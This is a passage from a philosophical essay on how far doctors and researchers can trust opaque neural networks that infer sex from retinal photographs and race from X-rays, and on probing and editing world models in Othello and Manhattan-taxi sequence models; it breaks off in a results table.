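
Someone who measured all five perfectly and combined them in the best way would then pick the man's eye about 65% of the time. But a retina with more branches usually has more nodes and a greater length of vessels, so the real figure is probably lower. The doctors did at least as well just by looking at the pictures. They might have learned something else from the 50 practice pairs. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group that practised without seeing the presentation.

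### A real difference may not be the one the network uses

An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues 2023), claims that the confirmed differences are the ones the network uses, because the researchers got the hypotheses from the network alone. This doesn't follow, because the last two phases tested eyes and didn't involve the network. They showed that men's retinas have more vessel branches, which would be true even if the network had never responded to branches.

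The source of the hypotheses is weak evidence about how the network tells sex. The researchers looked at suggestive pictures and listed 14 things they might mean. Men's and women's retinas seem to differ in many small ways, so a list that long was likely to include some true differences whatever the network was doing. It also included differences that the researchers failed to confirm. For instance, the "male" pictures had sharper discs, but real men's discs were not reliably sharper.

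Feature visualisation comes closer to a proper test than a heat map does, because it involves changing the input and watching the network's score. Something in the altered photographs made the network more confident that they showed men, but the program changed many things at once. People notice the tubes, yet a pattern too faint for anyone to see might have caused most of the rise in confidence, as in adversarial examples. The tubes were also thick, like the main vessels, whereas the confirmed differences are in the number of branches and their total length.

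A more direct test would change one feature at a time. For example, a researcher could lighten the area around the disc in photographs of men and see whether the network's answers moved towards "female". She could also test conflicting features by giving a man's photograph the lighter surroundings of a woman's disc but adding extra vessel branches.

Even a successful test would explain only the network she tested. The earlier version of the study shows how easily an explanation of one network can be taken for an explanation of another. Its main classifier had an AUC of 0.79 on the Vancouver photographs, but the researchers made the pictures with a simpler network, which scored 0.73, because its pictures were easier to understand. The published version leaves out the better classifier. Neither is Poplin's network, which did far better than both and so presumably used cues they missed.

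### Diabetic eyes

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, repeated the first steps on 2,967 photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease, so that the networks couldn't infer sex from differences in these. A network first trained on ordinary photographs reached an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to identify sex from healthy eyes reached 0.75.

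This time the heat maps differed by sex, highlighting the macula in women's eyes and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's. The researchers had not seen this difference in healthy eyes, so they suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's retinas differently. Women might be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to an advanced form of diabetic eye disease in which new vessels grow.

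A simpler possibility is that the pattern has little to do with diabetes. In 2021, Ilanchezian and colleagues used a differently designed network in a study that was not about diabetes, and found that the disc gave most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female". According to the 2025 paper, the features behind the networks' answers remain unclear, and a heat map can't show whether a network is responding to swelling, new vessels or something else.

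### Measuring the eye by hand

Takehiro Yamashita and his colleagues in Japan started with features that eye doctors already knew how to measure, such as the angles of the main vessels, how oval the disc is and the colour of the area around it. A simple statistical model that used 42 of these measurements identified the sex of people over 40 with 80.4% accuracy. Compared with men, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. The model did much worse on children.

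As in a retraining test, the new model showed that the 42 measurements contain a lot of information about sex, but not that Poplin's network uses any of it. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. They applied the model to 1,653 residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima, and still call the features behind the networks' predictions "elusive", even with heat maps and measurements. An earlier paper from the project, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, said that identifying them "proved impossible".

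Yamashita and colleagues take the gap between their 80.4% and the networks' 97% as a sign that their measurements miss something. However, the 97% is Poplin's AUC of 0.97, which is not an accuracy. (Korot and colleagues make the opposite mistake and list the accuracy of Yamashita's first model, 77.9%, as an AUC of 0.78.) If a network's scores for each sex follow bell curves of the same width, and there are as many men as women, its best possible accuracy is

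$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An AUC of 0.97 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. The formula also gives 85% for Korot's network and 72% for Munk's, close to their actual 86.5% and 73%. The gap is therefore probably nearer 11 points than 17, and part of it may come from the different groups of people in the studies. The measurements might explain most of what a network can do, or a network might do nearly as well using quite different cues.

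### What a doctor knows when she relies on the output

Suppose an ophthalmologist gets a retinal photograph with no name on it, runs it through Korot's network and concludes, correctly, that the patient is a woman. Neither she nor anyone else knows what in the photograph the network responded to.

According to Durán's computational reliabilism, she can be justified without knowing this, provided the network is reliable. He lists three kinds of *reliability indicators*, or evidence that an algorithm is reliable. The first is technical performance, which includes tests for programming errors and tests on new data. The second is scientific practice, for example whether the developers used sound data and whether the algorithm fits accepted theories. The third is social, and concerns whether other researchers have examined the algorithm, argued about it and come to rely on it.

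Korot's network does well on the first kind, since its developers tested it on new photographs from UK Biobank and from another hospital. Its record on the second is mixed, because the training methods were standard but there is no accepted theory of how men's and women's retinas differ to check the answers against.

The social evidence is harder to interpret. Groups in several countries have trained their own networks to do the task, which is good evidence that a photograph of the retina contains information about sex. Their success is much weaker evidence that this network is reliable for this doctor's patients, just as one chick sexer's skill doesn't guarantee the next one's.

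The purpose of the indicators is also unclear. If reliability alone justifies the doctor's belief, then she was justified before anyone tested the network, and the indicators only help other people find this out. If somebody has to have the evidence, the view requires more than reliability. An internalist would want the doctor to have the evidence herself. Durán's answer seems closer to saying that the research community holds it and the doctor relies on the community. This fits medicine well, since few doctors have checked the studies behind a blood test.

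On most views, the network's figures are too low for knowledge, even if they are high enough for justification. For a doctor who accepts the network's result whenever it classifies a patient as female, Zalabardo's ratio is 5.4 in UK Biobank and 3.0 at Moorfields. Both are higher than the 1.7 for pneumonia at Mount Sinai, but more than one in five of the network's female classifications at Moorfields were wrong. The doctor's belief is also unsafe, because she could easily have had a male patient and received the same result.

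She would do better to believe that the patient is *probably* a woman, which she can support by citing the published figures. She may still overestimate the probability if her patients have diseased foveas and she relies on the UK Biobank figure. Knowing which cue the network uses would help her see when a disease was likely to hide it.

### Instruments, witnesses and trained eyes

In "Computational Beliefs" (2019), Jumbly Grindrod asks how beliefs formed from the output of a computational process could be justified. A natural comparison is with instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer can know the temperature without knowing any physics. But somebody understands why the liquid rises, and can use that understanding to work out when a reading shouldn't be trusted, such as when the thermometer is in direct sunlight. Nobody understands the retinal network in this way, and Korot and colleagues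 learned only by testing that it is less accurate when the fovea is diseased.

Relying on the network can also be compared with relying on testimony. A doctor who asks a colleague for an opinion relies on a process in the colleague's brain that neither of them could describe. However, the colleague can say that she is unsure, answer questions about the case and take responsibility for a mistake. The network gives a score, which may work a little like a statement of confidence, but a doctor cannot ask it what made a particular photograph difficult.

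One of the trained ophthalmologists can say that a retina is probably a man's because the area around the disc is dark and the vessels have many branches. These are good reasons of the kind an internalist wants, yet she will pick the wrong eye from one pair in three. A colleague who uses Korot's network can give no reason that mentions the eye, but at Moorfields she would be right about nearly four patients in five. If they disagreed about a patient, it would be sensible to side with the colleague. An internalist can agree, because the colleague does have a reason, which is the network's record.

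### When reliability is not enough to act on

In "Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough" (2020), Andrew Smart and colleagues argue that people who use machine learning without understanding it are implicitly reliabilists. They say reliabilism may be an adequate account of when a belief is justified, but people who make decisions that can harm someone also need a *moral* justification, which a good record does not provide. They want human procedures around the model to provide that justification.

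Suppose a hospital used Korot's network to fill in missing entries for sex, and doctors then used those entries to interpret blood tests whose normal range differs between men and women. The network would be wrong about some patients, and telling them it was right about most others would be a poor justification. The hospital could have asked them their sex, and it should at least have given them a way to find and correct the mistake.

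This is a good objection to using the network, but it doesn't refute reliabilism as a theory of knowledge or justified belief. A reliabilist can say that the hospital had a justified belief about the patient's sex and was still wrong to act on it without asking. Durán himself separates trusting a medical algorithm's results from being justified in acting on them, in a 2021 paper with Karin Jongsma. The objection has more force against philosophers who think knowledge is whatever we may properly act on, since they can't so easily separate knowing something from being justified in acting on it.

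### Using a network to discover and using it to justify

Eamon Duede argues in "Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery" (2023) that philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook what scientists do with opaque models. He relies on an old distinction between the context of *discovery*, where a scientist comes up with an idea, and the context of *justification*, where she shows that it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake that bit its own tail. Chemists didn't need to know whether dreams are reliable, because they tested the idea in other ways.

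A network can suggest a hypothesis, as the dream did. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others. They looked at which inputs mattered most to its predictions, used this to guess a relationship between the properties, and then proved a theorem. The proof does not rely on the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody can follow how the network worked.

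Delavari's four phases fit this pattern well. The network's pictures suggested that men's retinas have more vessel branches, and measurements of 400 photographs support this. The measurements would be just as good as evidence if it turned out that the network relied heavily on shortcuts. The claim about diabetic eyes is still only a discovery in Duede's sense, because nobody has yet measured whether women's maculas swell more often.

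Opacity can still do some harm in discovery. Researchers may look for differences that don't exist if a picture is misleading, or overlook real ones if it is uninformative. Delavari and colleagues admit that their pictures never drew their attention to the macula, although other studies had pointed to it. Such mistakes waste time and leave facts undiscovered, but the later tests should keep them from leading to false conclusions.

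The ophthalmologist with the nameless photograph uses the network to justify her belief about one patient. No later measurement replaces that justification, so the network's reliability matters to her in a way it doesn't to Delavari. If she checked the patient's records, she would be using the network only for discovery and would hardly need it.

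## Telling a patient's race from an X-ray

Delavari and colleagues could name a few small differences between men's and women's retinas. Networks that tell a patient's race from an X-ray are more accurate than most of the retinal ones, and researchers have run many more tests to find out how they do it, but still have no such list.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them, and they warn against confusing it with genetic ancestry. Radiologists widely believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an image, and according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, they do no better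 than chance.

### Three hospitals' chest X-rays

The study relied mainly on three American collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The researchers trained a network on each collection and tested it on new patients from all three. The table gives the AUC for telling Black patients from the others.

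| Trained on | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

Across all three racial groups, the AUCs under external validation ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. (The abstract gives the top of the range as 0.99, but that figure comes from testing the Emory network on Emory's own patients.)

For other kinds of image, the networks only had to separate Black from White patients. On CT scans, which show the chest in slices, the AUC was 0.96 for new patients from the same source, and 0.87 and 0.90 for patients from two other sources. The AUC was 0.81 for mammograms and 0.91 for X-rays of the neck. For X-rays of the hand, the paper gives 0.87 in one table and 0.91 in another.

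Unlike the pneumonia detectors, the race networks lost very little accuracy at other hospitals, so most of what they use must be present at all three hospitals. They could still be using a shortcut. If American hospitals tend to X-ray Black and White patients slightly differently, a network could use that difference at all of them.

An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues did much worse, with an AUC of 0.66 on X-rays of 1,296 patients at another institution. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way the earlier group reused networks trained on other collections lowered its score. The estimate is also rough, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.79.

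### Candidate explanations, one at a time

Some possible cues were obvious. Studies have found, for instance, that Black Americans have denser bones on average and higher rates of heart disease. To test several such differences, Gichoya and colleagues gave simple statistical models facts from the patients' records but not the images.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Breast density | 0.54 |
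| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, CheXpert | up to 0.57 |
| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 |

The researchers also tested whether the image networks still worked when a possible cue was held roughly constant. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUC for Black patients was 0.95. The AUC also hardly varied with sex or age. If the networks had relied on the accumulated effects of poorer living conditions, older patients should have been easier to classify. To hide differences in bone density, the researchers cut off the brightest shades in the images and trained new networks. These reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94, though some bone may have remained visible.

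One result fits this pattern less well. When the researchers trained a network on images in which the racial groups had the same mix of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. They list this figure in a summary table but don't discuss it in the main text. Balancing a collection usually means discarding many images, which could explain the low score, but the network may also have lost a useful cue.

The record-based tests also have a weakness, because a record contains much less information than an image. The disease labels are fourteen yes-or-no entries, whereas an X-ray shows how large a heart is and how far fluid has spread. A network could therefore infer more about race from signs of disease in the image than it could from the labels.

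Several weak cues can also add up. If $k$ independent cues each have the same AUC on their own, and their values follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC of the best combination satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_k) = \sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function used earlier for the retinal networks. About 45 cues with an AUC of 0.61, or 224 with an AUC of 0.55, would be enough to reach 0.97. Real cues overlap, so a network would need more of them, but an X-ray contains a great many measurable details.

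The abstract of the 2022 paper says the study showed that the result is not due to proxies. The discussion section is more cautious, acknowledging that these and other features together could be partly responsible. The experiments support the more cautious position. They make it unlikely that any one of the recorded facts explains the result, and the recorded facts together fall far short of explaining it, but the experiments don't rule out that many finer differences together do.

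### Filtering, shrinking and cropping

Gichoya and colleagues then altered the images with filters. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves form the broad shapes, such as the outline of the chest, and high-frequency waves form edges and fine grain. A *low-pass filter* keeps the low frequencies, which blurs the picture, and a *high-pass filter* keeps the high ones.

Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blurring was obvious, and those trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also tried keeping only a narrow band of waves. One band of fine detail gave an AUC of 0.84 for White patients, and a finer one gave 0.75.

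The researchers also shrank the images. At 160 × 160 pixels or more, the AUC was at least 0.95. At 4 × 4 pixels, when an X-ray is sixteen grey squares, it was between 0.63 and 0.66. This is better than chance, but no better than the model that used only age, sex, disease and build. Sixteen squares might show roughly how large a patient is and how much of the picture the lungs fill.

Finally, they divided each image into a grid of nine patches. Blacking out any one patch made almost no difference, with AUCs of 0.90 or 0.91 for White patients. This is evidence that markers in the corners were not the only cue. The next table shows how well networks did when they received only one patch, with each result placed where its patch lies in the image.

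| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that in most cases one patch worked almost as well as the whole image, which is a fair description of only the top row. Still, the patches seem to contain much of the same information. If they were independent, combining them optimally would give an AUC above 0.99, but a network of the same design scored 0.94 on whole images.

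All of these tests involved training a new network for each filter, image size and patch, so a network trained on normal X-rays may never have used the fine detail that the networks trained on high-pass-filtered images learned to use.

### Tests on an unchanged network

Some of the other tests kept the same network and altered only its input images. The table gives the 2021 version's AUCs for Black patients.

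| Images given to a network trained on normal X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.94 |
| Lungs removed | 0.85 |
| Region highlighted by the heatmap covered | 0.79 |
| Everything except the lungs removed | 0.74 |
| Random noise added | 0.72 |
| Blurred | 0.64 |

(The published version gives different figures for noise, blur and the covered region, but they also show clear losses.)

These removal tests show more about what the original network used. It identified race better from X-rays with the lungs removed than from the lungs alone, so much of the information it used was outside them. But removing the lungs leaves a lung-shaped hole, so the network could still have used their outline.

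Blurring is a kind of low-pass filtering. New networks learned to cope with a good deal of such filtering, while the unchanged network lost most of its ability. Broad shapes are apparently enough to learn from, but the unchanged network seems to have needed finer detail as well. Or it might have failed because blurred X-rays were unlike anything in its training. Separating these explanations would require matching the amount of blur in the two tests and checking whether the unchanged network also became worse at other tasks, such as telling men from women.

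### One cue everywhere or many cues

Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the features responsible, either by location or by level of detail. The network may use many separate cues, but a single property of the whole image could produce similar results. If a machine gave one group's X-rays slightly higher contrast, the difference would be present in every patch, and blacking out one patch would hardly affect the network's accuracy.

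Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated one such property by asking whether race could be identified from the shades of grey in an X-ray without any of its structure. This means counting how many pixels have each shade and ignoring where they are, so shuffling the pixels would not change the counts. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that the counts were enough to identify race.

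Gichoya and colleagues had found that average brightness values for different tissues predicted race no better than chance (AUC 0.5). The information is therefore probably in how the shades are distributed. It could come from the body, since fat, muscle and bone absorb different amounts of radiation, but also from the strength of the beam or the software that adjusts the contrast. The test of the counts was also a retraining test, so the 2022 networks may not have used them.

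Sutariya and Petersen evened out contrast in small tiles across the image. This made no difference to how well they could detect race from the internal features of networks trained to detect disease. The result is some evidence against contrast as the main cue, though race was only weakly detectable in those networks even without this step.

### The way the X-ray was taken

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, studied how hospitals take and process the images. Sutariya and Petersen cite this paper as showing that technical factors, such as the view, contribute a great deal to the recognition of race. A chest X-ray can show the patient from the front, the back or the side, and staff often use a portable machine at the bedside when someone is too ill to stand. If one group has more bedside X-rays than another, the view carries information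 about race.

This weakens an argument in the 2022 paper, where Gichoya and colleagues point out that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were X-rayed in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Patients in the same building can still differ in which view they get and which settings the technician chooses. The researchers also found that networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location could still identify race, but one machine can be used with many settings.

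The view can't be the whole explanation, though. There are only a few views, and patients of every race appear in each of them, so a network that relied on the view alone would misclassify many patients. Lotter's findings make it likely that acquisition is one source of the cues, but they don't show that it accounts for an AUC of 0.98.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the ability comes largely from non-biological factors. RadDiff is a program that uses language models to describe how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers first trained a network that classified patients as White, Asian or Black with about 75% accuracy. They then gave RadDiff the X-rays that the network had most confidently classified as White or Asian.

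The program associated the White group with implanted drug ports and breathing tubes at a certain height above the fork in the windpipe. For the Asian group, seven of the program's top ten differences described normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relied on medical practice and context instead of anatomy.

There is little evidence that the network used the differences RadDiff described. Nobody removed a port from an X-ray to see whether the network's answer changed, so the descriptions may be true of the two groups even if the network used something else. RadDiff can also report only differences that its language models can describe, which excludes a faint pattern in the grain. On a benchmark with known answers, its first suggestion was correct 47% of the time.

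The 2022 study had already partly tested these cues. Its 14 disease labels, which included one for tubes and other devices and one for normal X-rays, together predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61. Ports and breathing tubes might help a network, but they can't explain why networks still succeeded on filtered images that nobody recognised as X-rays.

### Whether diagnostic networks use race

Gichoya and colleagues worried more about networks that diagnose disease than about networks that predict race. A diagnostic network could treat Black patients differently, and a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice. Such software is common. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

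*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already found that algorithms wrongly declared sick patients healthy more often when the patients were Black than when they were White. Gichoya and colleagues combined this with their own results and concluded that networks that can detect race "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes.

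That step needs more support. Researchers test whether a diagnostic network contains information about race by using a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from another model's internal activations. Banerjee and colleagues trained one on a network that had learned to detect disease, and the probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The main text of the published version omits this experiment. A probe is also newly trained, so the network's diagnosis may not depend on the information the probe finds.

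Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that a diagnostic network carried about as much information about race as one trained on ordinary photographs, which could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. They infer that diagnostic networks learned to exploit race only slightly, if at all. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker and colleagues also examined a larger general-purpose model for chest X-rays and found bigger differences between racial groups in its features, so a conclusion about one kind of network may not hold for another.

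In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure use directly. They took the internal features of six models, four of which were trained only on everyday images, and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient's race. They then trained a diagnostic classifier on what was left and compared its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the full features.

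| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Race was easier to predict from the features than heart failure was, but removing it lowered the classifier's performance only about a twelfth as much. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each characteristic is related to the findings that the classifier has to detect. For example, heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs, while race is only weakly related to most findings once such illnesses are taken into account.

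This result has two limits. First, a more flexible probe could still identify race with an AUC of 0.91 after the linear part was subtracted. Second, the researchers trained a new classifier after each removal. If the first classifier had used the race signal, the new one could have used other features instead, with little change in AUC. The small fall in AUC therefore shows that a classifier can perform nearly as well without the linear signal, but not that the first classifier didn't use it.

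Kim and colleagues also found that diagnostic AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC, and that removing race barely changed this gap. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they look, with some random error from the smaller groups. Unequal results are therefore poor evidence that a network uses race.

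Sutariya and Petersen trained diagnostic networks on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs and tested them at another hospital. Cropping lowered the AUC of a probe for race from 0.623 to 0.593 but hardly changed the diagnostic AUC, which went from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the probe's AUC further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC to 0.696. Neither method reduced the probe's success by much on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data.

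A conflict test would be more convincing. A researcher would change only the cues for race in an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changed. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped the markers between two images. Researchers can't yet do this properly for race because they don't know which features to change.

### Knowing a social category

People often learn social facts from physical evidence. Someone who sees a wedding ring can come to know that the wearer is married, although marriage is a legal status. A reliabilist can treat an X-ray as the same kind of evidence for race, even though race is a social category and no pixel contains it, provided that the evidence in the image correlates with race reliably enough.

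An AUC of 0.97 doesn't guarantee that most of a network's "Black" outputs are correct. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a network with that AUC can correctly label 91% of Black patients and mislabel 9% of other patients as Black. About 47% of the patients in the Emory collection were Black, so about 90% of the network's "Black" outputs would be correct. In CheXpert the share was about 5%, so only about a third would be correct. Zalabardo's ratio is about 10 in both collections because it doesn't depend on how common the target is, so a network can have a high ratio even when most of its "Black" outputs are wrong.

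Choosing a reference class also means deciding who counts as a possible patient. The study left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded that category in different ways. Race was unknown for 28% of the patients in CheXpert. A network that can output only "Asian", "Black" or "White" will be wrong about anyone who would choose another category. Its task would also change in a country with different official racial categories, even if the X-rays were the same.

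The target is also unusual because it depends on how patients describe themselves. Suppose a woman with one Black and one White parent describes herself as Black on a hospital form, and the network classifies her as Black. If she had ticked "White", her X-ray would have been identical and the network would still have classified her as Black. A belief based on its output is therefore not sensitive to her answer. It is also unsafe if she could easily have ticked the other box. The same kind of belief might be safe for someone who would never have considered another answer, so the network could give knowledge about some patients and not others, even though it works the same way for all of them.

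Training rewarded the network only for matching the answer recorded on the form, which is a reason to think its output is about that answer and not about something the form roughly indicates, such as ancestry or the way hospitals treat people. Gichoya and colleagues also have a good reason to keep the recorded answer as the target, because discrimination depends on how people identify and are perceived, and doctors almost never have genetic information about ancestry.

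A belief could be safer if it rests on many interchangeable cues. The token detector fails when a healthy patient has a token, whereas a network with a hundred independent cues can lose several and still give the right answer. The advantage disappears if the cues have a common source. If most of them come from the way hospitals X-ray different groups, a single change in practice could remove or reverse all of those cues.

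Biederman and Shiffrar could put the main cue for sexing chicks on one sheet of paper, but a complete description of the basis of a race network's detection might be a list of hundreds of slight differences in shade and shape, none of which matters much alone. A doctor couldn't check an X-ray against such a list by eye. Even after researchers had identified every cue, an internalist would probably have to accept the network's record of accuracy as the doctor's reason for believing it.

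## Sequence models trained on Othello games and taxi routes

A probe can find information about race inside a network that diagnoses disease, but nobody can yet change only that information and see whether the diagnosis changes. Othello makes this kind of test possible because researchers know what is on every square. They can look for a representation of the board inside a model that predicts moves, edit that representation, and see whether the predicted moves change.

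*Sequence models* learn to predict the next item in a list. Language models, the best-known kind, predict the next word or piece of a word. When the list consists of moves in a game or turns on a taxi ride, the correct next item depends on a board or street map that the model never receives. A model that is almost always right might be tracking the board, or it might rely on many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which. Researchers call an internal representation of the board or map a *world model*.

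### A model that never receives the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc that starts black may later be white.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The model received each square as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 mostly strategic games by human players. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on human games, and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

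To check whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised lists of moves can't explain the result.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A *linear* probe, which can only calculate weighted sums, did badly. A probe with an extra layer did very well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a complicated form.

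Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board. They used a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the accuracy per square at each probe's best layer.

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
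| With an extra layer: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains why the wording matters so much. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$. If the model stores $m$ and $t$ separately, a linear probe has to calculate $am + bt + c$ and call the disc black when the result is positive. To be right in all four combinations, it would need

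$$a+b+c>0,\quad -a-b+c>0,\quad a-b+c<0,\quad -a+b+c<0$$

The first two conditions add up to $c > 0$ and the last two to $c < 0$, so no weights can satisfy all four. The 75% is roughly what a probe would score if it could tell empty squares from occupied ones and guessed the colours of the discs, since about 53% of squares are empty.

An accurate probe does not prove that the model tracks the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from any activations that preserve the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, raises this worry about the first Othello probes and says that the linear result resolved it. A linear probe computes only weighted sums, which are too simple to reconstruct the board from the moves. Li and colleagues also applied their more powerful probe to an untrained model as a control, and it got about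 a quarter of the squares wrong.

Even so, as with the probes for race, the model might contain the information and never use it.

### Editing the board

To test whether the model used the board state encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues edited that state. They picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the square as black. They made the same adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information about the earlier moves. The list of moves stayed the same, so only the edit could have changed the model's prediction.

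If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong prediction therefore counts as two errors. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, which is about six wrong moves in 100 positions.

The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the model combines information about separate squares, because it could not have matched these boards to positions in its training games.

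Nanda and colleagues made the edit much simpler. They took the direction $v$ that their linear probe associated with, for example, "mine" on a given square, and added a multiple of it to the activations $x$ at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Changing a disc's owner in this way reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The researchers had found the direction by reading the board state from the model's activations, and adding it changed the model's predicted moves as the rules of Othello require.

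The intervention shows that the model uses the board, but it may also use other things. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first got the whole board right with the layer at which the model's legal moves were first settled. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often settled at an earlier layer. By then few squares are empty, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simple rule such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" might be enough. Yet edits late in the game still worked almost as well, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Othello-GPT therefore seems to have both a board and some shortcuts, like the imaginary classifier with a backup cue.

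Later work suggests that the finding extends beyond one small model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a model trained on Sudoku represented the puzzle by groups of cells that constrain one another instead of by single cells. A researcher who probed that model one cell at a time might have missed this structure, as Li and colleagues missed the simple code for "mine" and "yours".

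### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used data on New York taxi rides to generate routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". The researchers trained one model on the shortest routes between pairs of points and another on random walks.

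Both models did extremely well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were possible at the current intersection, and 97% of the shortest-routes model's routes between new pairs of points were the shortest available. A linear probe also identified the current intersection from the activations, with 91% accuracy for the shortest-routes model and 99% for the other.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's ability to produce legal next steps is weak evidence that it has a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until every column is full, a program could choose columns at random, without any information about the board. Its move would still be legal in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

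They therefore looked further ahead, testing whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination, and whether at least some continuations differed after routes that reached different places. They also forced detours, replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones and checking whether it still found a valid route to the destination. They applied the same tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT, where a detour is a different legal move. In the table, the first two columns give scores from 0 to 1, and the others give the share of routes or games that stayed valid when each step had the stated chance of a detour.

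| Model | Treats the same position alike | Tells positions apart | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
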